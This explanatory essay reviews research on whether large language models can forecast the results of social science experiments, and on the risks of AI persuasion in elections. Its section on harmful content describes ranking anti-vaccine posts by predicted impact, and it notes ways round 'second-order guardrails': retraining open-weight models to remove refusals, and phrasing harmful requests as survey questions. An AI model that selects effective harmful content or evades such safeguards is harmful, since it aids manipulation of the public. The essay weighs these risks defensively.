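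The newer models also overstated effects much less. For Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Astra, when a prediction was 10 points higher, the result was 8.6 to 9.0 points higher on average. For GPT-4, it was 5.6 points higher, but the comparison is loose because Vivalt used different experiments and asked for effects directly instead of simulating participants. The results do show that LLMs can forecast effects without grossly overstating them.

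Hewitt had also told Miller that researchers need to know how uncertain each prediction is. Vivalt asked the models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65.3%. Predictions with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a researcher could use the ranges to find the studies most worth running.

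Vivalt's sample may make the models look more accurate than they are. It consists of studies with detailed public plans, and only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from those plans could be matched to a suitable result and passed the checks. Studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. Vivalt compares the models with simple rules and past meta-analyses, not with experts who forecast the same effects. The comparisons also pool errors across very different studies, so they don't show whether newer models are better than GPT-4 at choosing among similar messages.

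### Simulations of particular people

The prediction study used invented people with a few demographic traits. Park, Willer and colleagues instead built an agent, often called a digital twin, for each of 1,052 real people from a long interview. The best-known result, the 85% in the headline of The Decoder's *1,000 AI agents can now predict human behavior with 85% accuracy*, is a ratio. Hullman and colleagues explain that the agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, an agent that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%.

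This is a fair way to allow for people's inconsistency, but a high score doesn't show that an agent has captured what is distinctive about a person. If 80% of people agree with a statement, an agent that always agrees will match 80% of them and miss every dissenter. Later work has been less favorable to digital twins. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions, and Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026) reports on a study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they modeled. These results matter more for predicting how a particular person will react than for forecasting average effects.

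Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a specific kind of data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies not included in the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of human answers. The social science simulator that Willer's lab is building relies on the same idea. But matching the distribution of answers more closely doesn't guarantee better predictions of treatment effects, so the simulator will need its own test on new experiments.

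### Whether simulated participants can replace real ones

Hullman and colleagues accept that simulations can help researchers explore ideas, but object to treating simulated answers as evidence about people. A model that was accurate in past experiments may be biased in the next one, and researchers can't detect this without human data. They contrast the correlation of 0.85 with one of roughly 0.5 that Cui and colleagues found across 156 experiments in psychology and management. In the same project, depending on the model, LLMs produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A likely reason is that simulated answers vary too little, which makes even a small difference between conditions look reliable.

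Hewitt largely agrees. He told Miller that people using a model need to know whether their case is similar enough to those researchers have tested it on, and that in most instances "I don't think we have that level of confidence quite yet." He thinks trust in the model matters less when researchers use it only to help choose conditions or question wording for a study with real participants.

Even within the archive's narrow range of mostly text-based American experiments, small changes in wording may make predictions less accurate. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that human and LLM ratings became less similar, to a degree that varied by model. They studied ratings of single scenarios, not treatment effects. But many experiments test the effect of changing a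 few words, and a model that mispredicts how people respond to such changes will mispredict those effects too.

Bickley raises the separate problem that companies can alter or withdraw closed models such as GPT-4, so other researchers can't repeat the work. The *Nature* version partly addresses this by reporting that correlations also remained high for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

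Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, calls LLMs "excellent" for prediction but doubts that their answers measure anything about the public. On this view, a simulated survey would still not be a real one even if LLMs became better at forecasting.

Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to correct the simulated one:

estimate = average LLM prediction in the simulated sample + average of (real answer − LLM prediction) in the human sample

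Suppose an LLM predicts average support of 70 across 10,000 simulated people. In a sample of 500 real people, average support is 50, but the LLM's predictions for those same people average 69. The correction is 50 − 69 = −19, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 19 = 51. Researchers can do this for each condition and then take the difference between conditions as usual. If the human sample is random and the simulated profiles represent the same population, the LLM's bias cancels.

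The savings depend on how well the model predicts individuals, so GPT-4's success at predicting average effects doesn't guarantee them. With a very large simulated sample and the best possible weighting, researchers need 1 − ρ² times as many human participants for the same precision as they would without the simulated sample, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real answers within a condition. A correlation of 0.3 would save only 9% of participants, and 0.7 would save 49%. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers choose among such methods and divide a budget between human participants and LLM predictions.

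## What Willer and his co-authors say follows for research, safeguards and elections

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer recommend LLM forecasts as an aid to experiments on people but reject them as a replacement. They also propose safeguards against misuse. Willer's own public statements mostly concern elections.

### Planning experiments with forecasts

For the *Nature* paper, the four researchers surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use LLM forecasts and what risks they saw. The researchers then used their archives of completed experiments to assess three uses (pilot testing, choosing which interventions to test, and finding results that need replication) and two risks (bias and misuse).

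A pilot is a small trial run that helps researchers improve their materials and decide how many participants the full study needs. Hewitt told Miller that before testing a way to raise trust in vaccines, for instance, he would "definitely first simulate that experiment" and use the results to support his intuition. He also said simulations could do harm if people used them to replace human experiments.

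Choosing a sample size from a simulated pilot is risky. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a researcher needs about 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² people in each group. In the speed-limit example, with a standard deviation of 20 and a true effect of 4 points, that is about 390. But if a simulation put the effect at 7 points and the standard deviation at 10, the researcher would recruit only 32 people per group and have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the real effect. Multiplying the forecast effect by 0.56, the correction from the earlier archive, and taking the standard deviation from human data would give about 410 per group, close to the 390 needed.

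Forecasts are more useful for deciding which messages to test. Suppose the true effects of 25 messages have a standard deviation of 2 points, and forecasts correlate with them at 0.47, the figure for survey megastudies in the 2024 version. A human pilot would need about 28 people per message, or 700 in all, to rank the messages equally well. If the standard deviation were 1 point, the pilot would need about 113 people per message. A forecast costing a few dollars can therefore save a lot of money, even though it is often wrong.

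However, if an LLM consistently underrates a certain kind of message, researchers who test only the messages it ranks highest will never discover the mistake. Testing a few randomly chosen low-ranked messages would guard against this. The check matters most for new issues and for groups with little presence online, where Bickley expects simulated respondents to be least reliable.

Forecasts can help researchers choose which studies to replicate, or repeat to see whether the result holds, by flagging published effects that look implausible. Suppose 30 of 100 published findings are false, and a model flags 60% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones. It would flag 18 false findings and 14 true ones. Repeating those 32 studies would test 18 false findings, compared with about 10 if the 32 were picked at random. A flag is a reason to repeat a study rather than dismiss it, because a model that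 has learned from existing research may expect conventional results, and the 14 true findings it flags might include the most surprising discoveries.

People outside universities may be more tempted to skip the human stage. Bickley notes that pollsters, market researchers and organizers of public consultations increasingly discuss "silicon sampling", the use of simulated respondents in place of real ones. Using simulations to draft a campaign's survey questions is close to what Willer's group recommends, but publishing simulated answers as public opinion is not.

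### The GUIDE-LLM checklist

Willer and Ashokkumar are among about 80 researchers who signed a checklist for reporting studies that use LLMs, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, call it GUIDE-LLM. Its 14 items ask researchers to report, among other things:

- what they used the LLM for and how far they automated the work
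- the exact model version, the date of access and the settings
- the exact prompts, and whether the model remembered earlier sessions
- how people checked the output
- whether the code is available
- funding and other ties, including free computing or access to models.

Such details matter because "ChatGPT" can refer to many different models, and small changes in a prompt can greatly change the answers. Even complete reporting may not make a study repeatable. Answers can still vary when researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and researchers can't adjust it in some newer models, such as GPT-5.

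The group chose the items by a Delphi process, in which experts vote in rounds and the organizers revise the list in between. Sixty-eight experts rated the first version and 80 voted on the second. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to stay. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the experts were also authors and that some parts of the world were underrepresented. Willer and the other signers don't necessarily support every item.

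None of the checklist's 14 required items covers the risk that a model saw the test material during training, which is a significant gap for prediction studies. That item is optional, as are comparison with other models and assessment of bias. Ashokkumar and colleagues did examine whether their model had seen the test material, but the checklist wouldn't have required them to. The checklist is meant to make studies transparent, so a badly designed study can still meet all its requirements.

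### Forecasts of harmful content

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could help someone spread harmful material. They had it predict how existing anti-vaccine social media posts would affect people's willingness to be vaccinated, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with the measured effects. The five posts that GPT-4 ranked most harmful lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 points on average.

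A correlation of 0.49 means that the predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in effects (0.49² = 0.24). Predictions for individual posts can still be far off, but for someone choosing a few posts to promote, even a moderately accurate ranking is better than choosing at random, as with the harmless messages above.

Ashokkumar and colleagues propose "second-order guardrails", which would stop a model from predicting which harmful content works best. A model that refuses to write anti-vaccine posts could still be used this way, because the posts already exist. The proposal would exempt researchers, as well as content moderators, who could use the same predictions to decide which posts to review first. The team told OpenAI and Anthropic about its findings three months before releasing the paper, giving the companies time to respond. Bickley argues for somewhat broader protections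 that would also cover using AI to optimize harmful messages or target them at particular people.

The exemptions make sense, but they would be hard to administer. A health agency that wants to know which false claims to rebut would submit the same posts as someone who wants to spread them. The company would have to judge the user as well as the request, and a strict system might exclude small charities or researchers without a well-known employer. The company would also need a workable definition of harm. A false claim about a vaccine is easier to classify than an accurate report of a rare side effect, which might lower vaccination intentions just as much.

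Open-weight models also forecast experiments well, and they are a more basic problem for second-order guardrails. Users can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor requests, and can retrain them to remove their refusals. The guardrails would therefore work mainly on models that companies host themselves.

Making predictions of this kind also takes little skill. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*, a study with Serbian participants, used LLMs that received a description of a person but no further training. Their predictions scored 0.29 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The study's warning that thousands of such agents might be useful to a manipulator even if each one is unreliable is only partly true. Averaging cancels errors that differ from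 agent to agent, but not the bias toward positive reactions that these agents shared. Predicting what people will like is also a different task from predicting what will change their minds.

Guardrails on hosted models could still be worth having, because they would stop casual misuse and keep the most accurate forecasts from some of the people who would abuse them. The value of these guardrails depends on how much better hosted models are than open-weight ones at forecasting, and on how much an LLM adds to what a manipulator can already do. In the main archive, pooled guesses by lay people were almost as accurate as GPT-4's predictions, so the LLM's main advantage may be that it is fast and cheap.

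Willer's group has made forecasting easier to use with a public demonstration, Stanford University's *Experimental Results Forecaster*, which predicts treatment effects on American adults. It runs on GPT-4o-mini to limit costs, so the accuracy figures for GPT-4 may not apply to it. Tools like this need their own safeguards, because a guardrail inside the model may not detect a harmful request phrased as an ordinary survey question.

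### Willer's statements about elections

In his first public comments on AI persuasion, in February 2023, Willer told Stanford HAI that AI raised "high-stakes questions" for lawmakers and that "we should get out in front of these issues from the start." He did not propose a particular law, but Bai called for "immediate consideration of regulations" on political uses of AI. Bai was thinking of mass campaigns that would use AI to write online comments, text messages and letters to newspapers.

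In late 2025 Willer said that the measured effects were small and would not alone "destabilize society", according to Stanford Report. But he thought that foreign or domestic actors might flood social media with divisive AI content before the 2026 midterm elections. He said it "would not be technically difficult to massively scale up AI-generated content".

These two statements are compatible, because the first concerns the effect of one message and the second concerns volume. But the total effect doesn't simply scale with volume. Suppose a message moves its readers by 3 points on the policy support scale, one voter in ten reads it, and, roughly as in the conversations with GPT-4o, 40% of the effect remains a month later, on election day. The average shift across all voters would then be 0.1 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points. A second message might add less than the first, and opponents can send messages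 too. Stanford HAI's suggestion that a few points could be significant across a whole electorate therefore depends on the messages reaching many people and the effect lasting.

Willer described a possibility, so a count of AI posts in the November 2026 midterms could not confirm or refute his warning. A count also would not measure reach, since a few posts might spread widely while many reach almost nobody. A proper test would measure how many voters saw AI-generated political content and how it affected their attitudes. The effect on attitudes is especially hard to measure because people who see divisive posts often already hold strong views. Researchers would need some form of random variation, such as a platform hiding the posts from a random sample of users.

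### Whether AI messages would deepen polarization

Willer's concern about polarization is based partly on an exploratory finding by Bai and colleagues about existing supporters. That finding can't show what would happen in a campaign with messages on both sides.

If a message in favor of a policy raises one person's rating from 80 to 84 and another's from 30 to 31.5, the gap between them widens from 50 points to 52.5, although both now like the policy more. These rounded figures follow the pattern that Bai and colleagues found. If both people also read an opposing message with the mirror-image effect, they end at 82.5 and 27.5, a gap of 55. If messages instead move everyone equally, by 2.75 points, and each person sees only a message for their own side, the gap grows to 55.5. Who sees which message can therefore matter as much as whether AI text appeals especially to supporters, but the experiments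 assigned messages at random.

Willer's warning about the midterms also involves a different kind of polarization. He spoke of campaigns designed to drive a wedge between Americans and of "negative discourse", which suggests hostility between the parties. Bai and colleagues measured support for policies, and their messages were calm and factual. The Strengthening Democracy Challenge measured partisan animosity, but its treatments were meant to reduce it. The warning is plausible, but these experiments give little direct evidence for it.

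The warmer ratings in Lu and colleagues' gun-control experiment suggest that AI might also reduce hostility. Lu told Stanford Report that social media companies could use this effect by attributing accurate, balanced information to AI, which might be "one small way to help curb polarization." This would depend on the companies acting in good faith.

### Disclosure, watermarks, detection and refusals

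Bai, Willer and colleagues list several possible responses to AI persuasion, including disclosure of AI authorship, watermarks, detection and models that refuse some political requests, but each response has a serious weakness.

The group later found that AI labels made little or no difference to persuasion, which weakens the case for disclosure as a safeguard against persuasion. Malicious campaigns are also unlikely to label their own posts. A disclosure law may still be worthwhile as a way to inform voters, hold campaigns responsible or help researchers measure how much AI content circulates.

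Watermarks don't rely on the sender's honesty in the same way. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but software can detect. The company that runs a model can add one automatically. But rewriting the text can weaken the pattern, and someone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

Detection software looks for signs of AI writing in text that has no watermark. Bai's readers couldn't recognize AI messages, but software may do better. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* tested nine open-weight models on text from three social media platforms and found that even the most advanced could be told apart from human users. The study was meant to test whether LLMs can stand in for people in simulations, so the result doesn't show that a detector would catch someone trying to evade it.

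Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if AI posts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are by AI, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of human posts. It would flag 90 AI posts and 198 human ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged posts would be human. Deleting posts automatically would be unfair at that rate, and it would be more reasonable to use the flags to choose which accounts to investigate further, since an account's many posts and the timing of its activity provide more evidence.

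Hosted models can be made to refuse to write some kinds of political message, but a rule against all persuasive political text would also block legitimate uses. Campaigns can legally argue for a smoking ban, and many already pay people to write such arguments. Costello, Willer and colleagues used an AI canvasser to reduce prejudice toward undocumented immigrants, which is also political persuasion. A narrower rule against deception or impersonation would fit Willer's concerns better.

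### A nonpartisan AI voter guide

Willer's group is also trying to use AI to help voters. The AI for Public Benefit Lab at Stanford University lists a working paper by Mernyk, Kamphorst, Sivakumar, Bonica and Willer, *A Nonpartisan Source-Grounded AI Voter Guide*. "Source-grounded" means that the guide bases its answers on identified documents rather than only on what the model learned in training. Readers can compare an answer with its source, which should make errors easier to find.

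According to the paper's full title, people found the guide trustworthy and it affected how they intended to vote. Neither finding alone shows that the guide helps voters, because people may trust a subtly biased guide, and a persuasive advertisement can also change voting intentions. A better measure would be whether people who used the guide were more likely to choose the candidates and ballot measures that matched their own priorities. Reviewers, preferably from different parties, would need to check the guide's accuracy separately.

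A nonpartisan guide can still affect the vote. If one candidate's policies are closer to what most users want, an accurate guide will help that candidate. But a small bias in the selection of sources could produce the same shift, so the direction of the shift can't show whether a guide is fair. Reviewers would need to inspect its sources and ask it matching questions about each side. These checks matter more as more voters trust the guide, because a single mistake could then mislead many people in the same direction.
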